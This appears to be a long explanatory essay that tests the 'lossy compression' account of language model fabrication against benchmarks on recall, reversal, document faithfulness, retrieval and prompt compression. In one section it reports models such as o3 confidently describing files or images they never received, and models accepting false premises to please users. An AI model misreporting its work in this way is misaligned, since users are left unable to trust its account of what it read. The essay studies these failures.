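Some rankings have begun to give credit for caution. Artificial Analysis' profile of one model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in the company's general Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed its index for models that make decisions, so that the score depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether it is right. One part of that index, a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, now lets models decline to answer. OpenAI's researchers had criticised the original exam, along with eight other tests, for giving no credit to "I don't know".

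### Objections to the statistical account

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a training text the size of the web can contain many facts only once, because developers deliberately remove duplicate pages and the web is full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats, such as those in the minutes of public meetings. In many collections of data with a long tail, the share of items that appear once also stays about the same as the collection grows, so more text adds new rare facts as well as further mentions of old ones.

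The assumption that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true matters more. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must fabricate at all from the claim that it does so at a rate close to the share of unseen facts. Without the assumption, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the number of training documents. The bound no longer guarantees any fabrication once that number exceeds roughly the number of possible unseen statements divided by K, the theorem's measure of how sparse facts are. If the assumption holds, this error term doesn't depend on the number of documents, and a calibrated model's fabrication rate stays close to the share of facts that remain unseen, however much text developers collect. *Innovation* also derives other lower bounds on the rate.

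Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies only to calibrated models, and both papers say that fabrication can be avoided. Some readers have concluded that it is inevitable because the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper includes the word "must". OpenAI's researchers describe a simple program that never fabricates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it couldn't write a letter or continue a story.

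The singleton rate also doesn't predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong. The calculation assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The error rate will be higher if they ask more often about obscure people and lower if they mostly ask about famous ones. Post-training also changes the error rate.

The proposed scoring also simplifies what a good answer is. The theory counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a biography in which everything is false. The categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out answers that are vague, hedged or followed by a question to the user. The researchers acknowledge both problems and defend their scheme as a practical improvement on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong. They add that letting a model search for documents doesn't remove the incentive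 to guess, because when the search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" under the usual scoring.

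## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A language model that gets a fact wrong can often produce it after a hint, or after generating some text before it answers. Missing detail therefore can't be the whole explanation for such an error, although under both the compression and statistical accounts, a wrong answer is a sign that the weights don't contain the right one. A JPEG is different, because opening the file again won't bring back a detail the encoder discarded.

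### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common these errors are. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten questions about each. They then tested 13 models with and without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer). Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, for a total of more than 4 million responses.

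One of the facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions about this fact fall into four groups.

- Two give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it.
- Two direct questions, in different words, ask for the bassist's name without showing the article.
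- Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model answers correctly more than half the time on at least one of the two questions that include the article. They count it as known if the model answers correctly more than half the time on each of the four direct and reverse questions. They tested encoding with the model's thinking turned off so that it couldn't work out the answer from other facts. Vague answers and refusals were rare, so most failures were false statements.

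| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.7% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, though, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not recalled. By contrast, the smallest Gemma model failed to encode six out of seven facts, as we would expect if its weights had too little room to store them.

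Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 per cent of those from the unpopular ones. In a test with ordinary questions, the model would make many errors on obscure subjects, and these could be mistaken for signs that it had lost the facts.

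### How far the result reaches

The definition of knowing a fact is strict, because a model must answer all four questions about it correctly, two direct and two reverse. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 per cent, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for only about 65 per cent. Even if only the direct questions counted, GPT-5 would fail to recall about 16 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them, more than three times the share it had not encoded.

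Wording mattered much less than direction. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. Wang and colleagues' adapters did much worse on paraphrased questions, but each fact had appeared in only two sentences.

More seriously, the article may help a model guess the missing name. The text before the name, typically about 100 words, can reveal a period, a place and a profession. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model's low score suggests that the articles seldom revealed the answer. But larger models are better at guessing, so 95 to 98 per cent may overstate how much the leading models had stored. Repeating the test with articles written after a model's training would show how much of the score comes from guessing.

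Using Wikipedia also favours the models. Developers are likely to give it priority in their training text, and Calderon and colleagues describe its facts as relatively prominent. The researchers also discarded a fact if a web search found more than one answer to any of its questions or left the question unclear, which probably removed some poorly documented subjects.

The results are therefore compatible with *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, in which even the largest models failed on the most obscure facts, with or without thinking. Thinking should have helped if those facts were in the weights but hard to recall. The most likely explanation is that large models have stored most of Wikipedia's facts, including many they don't readily recall, but lack many facts that few pages mention. Either compression or a gap in the training text could explain why those facts are missing.

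### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported earlier, in *The Reversal Curse*, that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used training sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington was the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt gave such a description and asked for the name, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

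Language models trained on "A is B" often fail to recall that B is A, which is called the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order.

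The training method also affects recall. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80 per cent of the answers right on one reversed task, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, got none right.

These errors can occur without any loss of the training text. Suppose a model has learned the sentence about Barrington so well that, given her name, it predicts the rest with near certainty. An arithmetic coder using those predictions could store the rest of the sentence in almost no bits and restore it exactly. The same model could still fail when someone names the film and asks who directed it. Next-token training rewards learning the link from the name to the film, but if no training text goes from the film to the name, learning that link saves no bits.

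Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise the answers to reverse questions even when they couldn't produce them. When the questions were multiple-choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

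The multiple-choice result doesn't fully support that conclusion. The options for the question about Paterson include the name "Love and Money", so a model could work in the original direction, starting from the band and checking whether it leads to Paterson. A correct answer therefore shows that the weights contain enough information to answer the question, but not that they contain a separate link from Paterson to the band.

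### How thinking brings facts back

Thinking before answering cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points on facts from unpopular pages and by 11.3 points on facts from popular ones. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help.

Thinking could help only by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting how many of a model's eight attempts at each question were right. Models trained to think became more consistent, which greater variety alone can't explain. The larger Gemma models, which were prompted rather than trained to think, were more likely to get at least one answer right but became less consistent.

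Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20 per cent of those it had not encoded.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps recall, using models whose thinking they could switch on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This text contains no information about the answers, but accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens evidently give the model more computation to find the answer, although on one of the sets the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

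Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking must help as well. With thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from that list, removed the one that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. It again answered correctly. When filler of the same length replaced those facts, it named the seventh king.

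The facts a model generates while thinking can be false. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all of these facts were correct and 26.4 per cent of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the generated facts and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

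Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. They concluded that the models' default reasoning was not the best they could do for recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning could improve it.

### Right answers that never come out

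A model may store some facts that it never gives as answers, however often someone asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They put roughly 1,700 factual questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, collected 1,000 answers to each question, and compared two ways of ranking the answers.

The external rankings used only the probabilities in the model's output. For the internal ranking, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer ranked higher. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40 per cent, with gaps ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

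For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer. For 9 per cent of all questions, the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. The model's internal activity contained evidence about the answer that didn't appear in its output. This doesn't prove that the model had stored the whole fact, because ranking an answer that someone else supplies takes less information than producing it.

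In other cases, a model gives a wrong answer even though the right one has a high probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Several ways of starting the name, such as "Saint" and "St", had a combined probability of about 50 per cent. A token that begins "Moscow" had 31 per cent, more than any other single token, so a program that always picks the most likely token chose it.

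Yeom and colleagues tested nine post-trained models and found that, in 16 to 47 per cent of wrong answers, the model had given the first token of a correct answer a probability of at least 20 per cent. The share rose with model size. These figures overstate how often a model had the answer, because if the correct answer is Adam Smith, a high probability on "Adam" counts even when the model goes on to write "Adam Levine". In about four-fifths of the cases, the model started with a matching token and then went wrong. Cases like the cathedral, where the model chose a different first token, made up only 3 to 10 per cent of all errors.

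### How a model registers that it knows a name

A signal that distinguishes the facts a model has stored from those it hasn't could help the model decide when to decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in two Gemma 2 models and a Llama 3.1 model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content.

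One feature responded to names that the model could answer questions about, and another to names it couldn't. Both responded to the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. For example, the first was active for the film "12 Angry Men", and the second for "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist.

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost every question in their test. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chatbot version. Post-training seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned in pretraining.

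In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the online publication Transformer Circuits Thread. Features that lead to an "I can't answer" response appeared to be active by default when a user asked a question. Familiar names activated other features that suppressed these default features. The model therefore answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined the same question about an unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

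The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name, although it had no paper title to go with it. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it had when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

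This example fits Li's finding that models often know a famous institution but not its founding year. A signal attached to a whole name can't show which facts about that name are missing. The traced mechanism is also incomplete. The interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan.

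A model can also produce a familiar name in place of a rare one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives an example in which a model given a description of Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, answered "Elon Musk". The paper attributes the error to associations that training had strengthened between the description and the more famous name.

Other signals relate to a particular answer and not just to a name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was stronger before the wrong answer in about 73 per cent of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked models for the word that matched a definition. They found signals that distinguished failures from successes, and two of these signals were available before the first output token. The models' stated confidence distinguished failures from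 successes no better than chance. But none of the signals reliably showed whether the model would recognise the word it had failed to produce.

Unlike the image decoders in earlier sections, a language model has a record of which details are uncertain, although it is partial and sometimes wrong. When HiFiC changed two digits in a photograph, the compressed file contained no such record, so the decoder had no basis for drawing those digits differently. Some language model fabrications occur because the model's record fails or because post-training hasn't taught the model to act on it, even if the missing fact itself was lost in compression.

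### Coarse storage and slow recall

A defender of the compression account could reply that facts described as "encoded but not known" are stored incompletely, which is why the model recalls them only with the right prompt. Under rate-distortion theory, a memory can keep a fraction of a bit about each fact. A hint in the prompt would then supply the missing bits, much as correction bits do in a compressed file.

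Experiments with hints are compatible with this reply. When Xia and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism", it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When they told it the word began with "u", it answered correctly all 20 times. Across six models and all the English words they had failed to produce, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with simply trying again, and giving a wrong letter lowered it. A letter carries at most 4.7 bits of information, but that can rule out most of the candidates. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model retrieves the word or searches among the few that fit.

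In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model has stored but fails to recall from facts it hasn't stored. When they supplied the first token of the right answer, 16 models corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of more than one token. Some of these corrections could be guesses, because someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it.

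The researchers therefore also gave four of the models false starts to the same kind of answer that had been about as probable as the correct start. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The weights evidently held some information about these answers, but the modest difference suggests that it was often incomplete.

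Calderon and colleagues' data also support the compression explanation. Among the facts each Gemma model had encoded, the share it could recall without thinking rose from 6 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 24 per cent at 4 billion, 37 per cent at 12 billion and 47 per cent at 27 billion. More capacity therefore seems to make stored facts easier to recall, although Calderon and colleagues write that larger models store more without necessarily recalling it better. The share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled did rise with model size before levelling off. Rare facts are also harder to recall, which fits the idea that training devotes less capacity to them.

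The reply fails for facts that thinking recovers. Thinking uses only the question and the weights, and no calculation can add information about a random fact, as in the proof of the coverage-compression bound. If a model consistently gives the right answer after thinking, the weights must have contained enough information to produce it. That information wasn't lost, whether the model stored the fact itself or worked it out from others. The model is unlikely to have just been lucky, because it had to be right more than half the time on each of four questions.

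These errors are more like what happens when a decoder doesn't have time to read a complete file properly. Yu and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this because it depends only on what the compressed form contains, which thinking doesn't change.

GPT-5 recalled 21.5 per cent of the facts in the test only after thinking, and lost detail can't explain its failure to recall those directly. It recalled another 12.2 per cent only when it could see the original article. The article adds information of its own, so some of these facts may be stored as coarsely as a defender of the compression explanation supposes.

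## Errors made when no stored detail is missing

If a user pastes a contract into a chatbot, asks for its end date and gets a different date, the cause can't be a detail that pretraining discarded, because the correct date is in the prompt. Other errors also occur without any loss from the training text, such as when a model repeats a falsehood that it learned correctly, makes a slip in reasoning or describes a file that it never received. All of these errors count against the strong form of the compression account, in which every fabrication results from lost information.

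### Mistakes with the document in the prompt

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting fabrications, measures how often models add unsupported content to summaries. In late 2025 it launched a harder version of its test, in which models summarise more than 7,700 articles and are told to use only the information in each one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with unsupported content in 3.3 per cent of its summaries. The rate was 13.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10 per cent for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models that reason before they answer. Longer and more complex articles led to more errors.

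A lack of stored facts probably doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's result, since the model had encoded 98 per cent of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. One possible explanation is that the instructions also forbade inference, and models trained to reason may draw inferences anyway.

The error rates depend on the checker. Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), reports that automated checkers still have difficulty identifying these errors. It presents a second method, FaithJudge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists FaithJudge error rates from 6.26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B.

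*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares what models can do from memory, with a search engine and with a supplied document. The memory questions all have answers in Wikipedia. In the document test, a response fails if any of its claims lacks support in the document or if it avoids the user's request. The table gives the percentage of satisfactory responses.

| Model | From memory | With search | With a document |
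|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Each column uses different questions, so only the models' relative positions can be compared across columns. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled about half as many facts as o3 but was much better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was slightly worse at keeping to a document. If lost facts caused both kinds of error, we would expect the two scores to rise and fall together.

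The document scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating error rates. When Cheng and colleagues compared their two judge models with human ratings of 320 responses, the judges agreed with people 76 and 72 per cent of the time. A judge that passed every response, and so caught no errors, would have agreed about 79 per cent of the time.

Models also misdescribe pictures they are given. No model scored above 46.9 per cent on the image questions in the same set of tests. One response about a mural said the artist's signature was in white letters in the corner, but it was in black letters below the painting. The false detail was plausible, like a fabricated birthday, because artists often sign in the corner, but the correct detail was visible in the image.

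### Questions about people who aren't in the documents

The clearest evidence comes from tests using documents about an invented world. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) filled a database with made-up people, organisations and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. Some questions were about an entity that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer had to be fabricated. Others were about a detail that a particular document left out.

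Given 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5, the best of 35 models, fabricated answers to 1.19 per cent of the questions that the documents did not answer, even at its most favourable settings. The median model fabricated answers to about 25 per cent. Finding a fact and noticing that it is absent are evidently separate skills, since Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 90 per cent of questions about facts in a single document but fabricated answers to 53 per cent of the questions that had no answer.

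Model size did not reliably predict fabrication. At their best settings, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had fabrication rates of 40, 50 and 27 per cent respectively. The amount of text mattered more for some models. GLM 4.6 fabricated 7 per cent of the time with 32,000 tokens of text, 14 per cent with 128,000 and 70 per cent with 200,000, although its weights, and therefore the facts stored in them, were the same each time.

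Roig also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. A temperature of zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47 per cent of the combinations of model, document length and hardware.

The compression account would explain these errors only if it added the claim that the model also compresses its prompt and loses detail there. Even that wouldn't fully explain answers about invented people who appear nowhere in the documents, since there is no detail about them to lose.

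### What looking things up fixes

Retrieval, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, is the most direct remedy for a fact missing from the weights. It works whether the model lost the fact or never saw it. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 55 per cent of Cheng and colleagues' questions incorrectly from memory. It was wrong on about 10 per cent of a different set when it could use a search engine, even though the researchers had removed questions from that set that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the gap in error rates is large.

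Retrieval adds new places for errors. The system has to find the right page, and the model has to read it correctly and add nothing the page doesn't support. Wang and colleagues say that retrieval moves the bottleneck from memory to finding and verifying information.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, show how often the last step fails. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with every page that its overview cited. Of these claims, 11 per cent lacked support: 7 per cent were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7 per cent were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4 per cent were claims on which the cited pages disagreed.

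Some of these claims may have been true, since a model can add a correct fact from its weights, and the researchers' software didn't read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. The credibility of the cited sites had little connection with how faithfully the overviews reported them, so better sources alone would not solve the problem.

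*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports much worse results for medical overviews. The cited text supported 47.1 per cent of the statements with a readable citation, or an estimated 56.7 per cent after correcting for the automated checker's strictness. Yet in the study of trending searches, 95 per cent of health claims were consistent with the cited pages. One likely reason for the gap is that the medical study checked each statement against its own citation, while the other study accepted support from any page the overview cited. A statement linked to the wrong one of those pages would fail only the medical study's check.

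Tools that read private records also make errors. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a tool built into a hospital's electronic records. The tool invented clinical details 12 per cent of the time and did not use most of the available records.

Much lower rates are possible. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explored databases and reported what they found. Most models reported only what the data could support, and the others made unsupported claims in fewer than 5 per cent of their findings on average. In one recurring error, a query of hospital data returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the patient's condition. This closely resembles the gap-filling that the compression account describes, but the gap came from a database query, not from training.

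### Falsehoods learned from the training text

Suppose 1,000 web pages explain the origin of a proverb, and 900 of them repeat the same false story while the other 100 give the true one. A model that gives the false story a probability of 90 per cent needs an average of 0.47 bits per page to encode which story comes next. A model that gives the true story that probability needs 3.00 bits. Pretraining therefore favours the first model, so in this case better compression makes the error more likely.

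*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that the training objective does not inherently favor truth. It cites TruthfulQA, a 2022 test that showed models reproducing common human misconceptions, and presents its own experiments with coherent falsehoods as a controlled version of that finding. Coherence matters because a model would need extra bits to encode each of 900 unrelated errors, but it can learn one false story repeated 900 times as easily as a truth.

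Outdated facts cause errors in the same way. If most of the training text names a company's previous director as the current one, a model that has learned the text well will do the same. Wang and colleagues list outdated knowledge and conflicting evidence among the sources of error that their experiments don't cover.

Retrieval can correct such errors, but it can also introduce new ones. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. When a rumour is recent, a chatbot may get the false claim from a web search rather than from its weights. Checks like the one on AI Overviews wouldn't catch this, because a cited page can support a false claim.

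The compression account could explain falsehoods learned from the training text only if that text itself counts as a poor copy of the world. Yu and colleagues' formula measures the information lost in training, and none is lost when a model accurately learns a false statement.

### Errors in reasoning and spelling

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small simulated worlds whose true state is known exactly. Strong models almost always said correctly whether an object was present. They made many more errors on questions about cause and effect, with error rates of 20.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.3 per cent for GPT-5.5.

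The layout of the prompt also affected accuracy. When the prompt showed the world as a grid, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required rotating a point of view. On counting questions in the same layout, the reasoning model o3-mini remained almost perfect, while GPT models that don't reason before answering fell to between 13 and 25 per cent. Changing the layout doesn't change the facts, so these errors must come from how the models process those facts.

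Spelling errors have a similar cause. A model receives a word such as "strawberry" as one or a few tokens rather than as ten letters. The tokens identify the word exactly, so no information is lost, but to count the letter r, the model must first work out which letters the tokens contain. Chatbots became well known for getting this count wrong. Tokens also seem to have caused some of GPT-5's errors in Bie and colleagues' long sums.

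A defender of the compression account could say that the model has stored the rules of reasoning, or the spelling of its tokens, too coarsely. Zhou and colleagues' finding that lower-precision weights damage reasoning gives this some support. But the argument about rare facts gives no reason to expect such damage to skills, because common words and basic rules appear constantly in training text and should be among the last things a model loses.

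### Files never read and premises never checked

A chatbot may say that it has read a file, looked at a picture or run a program when it hasn't. In one test, OpenAI deleted the images from questions about them. Hetzscholdt reports in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that the company's o3 model still answered 86.7 per cent of the time.

Hetzscholdt blames training that rewards complete-looking answers. Users notice and criticise a refusal, while a made-up analysis can pass for success. OpenAI's researchers found the same incentive in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A file upload can also fail without warning, so the user may not realise that the model has nothing to read.

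Under rate-distortion theory, a decoder can produce realistic output even when it receives zero bits about the source, as when a model describes a missing image. But the theory doesn't explain why the model fails to mention that the image is missing, so the compression account would have to rely on post-training to explain that. As remedies, Hetzscholdt suggests that systems report which files they actually read, that answers quote their sources, and that tests reward an honest "I couldn't read this".

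Models also tend to accept mistakes in a user's question. If someone asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the right response is that she won two. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, includes questions with false premises like this one. Every model tested made factual errors on these questions and on confusingly worded ones, while plain knowledge questions caused the fewest errors.

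This pattern suggests that models often have the relevant facts but don't use them to challenge the question. To confirm this, an experimenter would also have to ask about each fact directly. Human ratings that favour agreeable answers could teach a model to accept false premises. Pretraining could do so too, because most questions in ordinary text have true premises and are usually followed by an answer.

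### Extending the account to the prompt

Wang and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of facts may strain a model's working memory the way training strains its weights. They apply the same formula to a working memory of B bits shared among the facts in the prompt, so the lowest possible error again rises with the number of facts.

Wang and colleagues then gave large models, including Kimi-K2-Instruct, prompts containing many facts and asked, in different wording, about facts near the middle. Errors increased with the number of facts. They call this a qualitative analogue, not a quantitative test of their theorem.

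Their caution is justified because nobody has measured B for a prompt. A standard transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token, so its storage grows with the prompt. Errors could also increase because irrelevant facts interfere with the model's use of relevant ones, or because the model uses the middle of a long text poorly. If researchers choose B to match the observed errors, the formula can fit almost any increase. A better test would keep prompt length fixed and vary the number of independent facts. If working memory is the limit, repetitive filler should cause few errors because it takes few bits to store.

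In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025) apply the idea to models that use several passages of evidence to make a yes-or-no judgement. They showed two models the same passages in different orders. The models' probabilities changed with the order, and their spread grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. Averaging the predictions over 16 orders made them more accurate.

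The logarithmic growth is a testable prediction. Chlon and colleagues derive it from an assumption about how the effect of a passage's position fades further along the prompt, not from a limit on memory. Reordering the passages also doesn't remove any of them, so no evidence is missing.

They also propose a rule for deciding when a model should answer. If q is the lowest probability of success across the different orders, and p is the reliability that the user wants, the number of bits needed is

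p × log2(p / q) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A reliability of 95 per cent requires 2.9 bits if q is 10 per cent and 5.1 bits if q is 2 per cent. The system answers only if its measured "information budget" is at least that large.

In an experiment with 528 questions, a model using this rule declined to answer 24.1 per cent of them and had a fabrication rate between 0 and 0.7 per cent. The researchers already knew the correct answers and calculated the budget from the probability that the model gave to them, so the result doesn't show that the rule can detect errors when nobody knows the answer. Only 80.5 per cent of the attempted answers were right by a separate measure of accuracy. Chlon and colleagues restrict their method to cases where something can check the result, such as a database or a software test, and exclude open-ended writing without such a check.

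The compression account makes firmer predictions when a system actually compresses the prompt. To save computing power, some systems replace a long text with a few special tokens, and researchers can set the number. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) reports that these systems tend to keep details that fit a text's main theme and lose surprising ones. This resembles the loss of rare facts in pretraining.

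Losing detail to compression can cause failures other than fabrication. In *LatentPress* (2026), stronger compression led to well-formed answers with the wrong fact, but also to blank output, repetition and refusals to answer questions that the model could answer from the full text. *Lost in Compression* (2026) tested programs that shorten prompts by deleting words, and found that a newer model couldn't recover what the programs had deleted. Claude models refused to answer at most 0.7 per cent of questions when given the full passage, but up to 11 per cent when given shortened Chinese passages.

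More memory doesn't always reduce errors. *FlexComp* (2026) describes cases where a model answered correctly from a very short summary of the context and wrongly from a longer one. In one case, the context mentioned several filming locations, and the model answered "Hollywood", which wasn't among them. The extra details seem to have given it more ways to make a mistake.

The lossy compression account makes testable predictions about errors on compressed prompts, and some of those predictions are wrong. It can't predict an error rate for ordinary prompts because no one has measured the relevant capacity. Until someone does, calling errors on ordinary prompts "compression" doesn't explain them.

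### Causes and remedies

The table includes the errors from earlier sections for comparison. Where no experiment has tested a remedy, the table lists the most plausible one, marked as untested.

| Error | Main cause | Does lost training detail explain it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about a rare fact in the training text | Too little capacity or too few mentions | Yes | Retrieval or a larger model |
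| Wrong answer about a fact never in the text | No information, and a reward for guessing | No | Retrieval, or training to decline |
| Wrong answer about a stored fact | Failed recall | Only if the fact is stored incompletely | Thinking before answering |
| Claim that the supplied document doesn't support | Poor use of the document | No | A model that scores well on this task, and shorter documents |
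| Common misconception or outdated fact | False or old training text | No, and better compression can make it worse | Reliable, current sources (untested) |
| Mistake in reasoning or arithmetic | Unreliable procedure | Mostly no | Thinking, or running code |
| Miscounted letters | Tokens that hide the spelling | No | Spelling the word out, or running code (untested) |
| Description of a missing file or image | Training that rewards complete-looking answers | No | A record of what the system read, and rewards for admitting failure (untested) |
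| Acceptance of a false premise | Unclear, possibly ratings that favour agreement | No, if the model has the fact | Rewards for correcting the user (untested) |
| Wrong answer from a compressed prompt | Detail lost from the prompt | No, the loss occurs after training | Usually, keeping more of the prompt |
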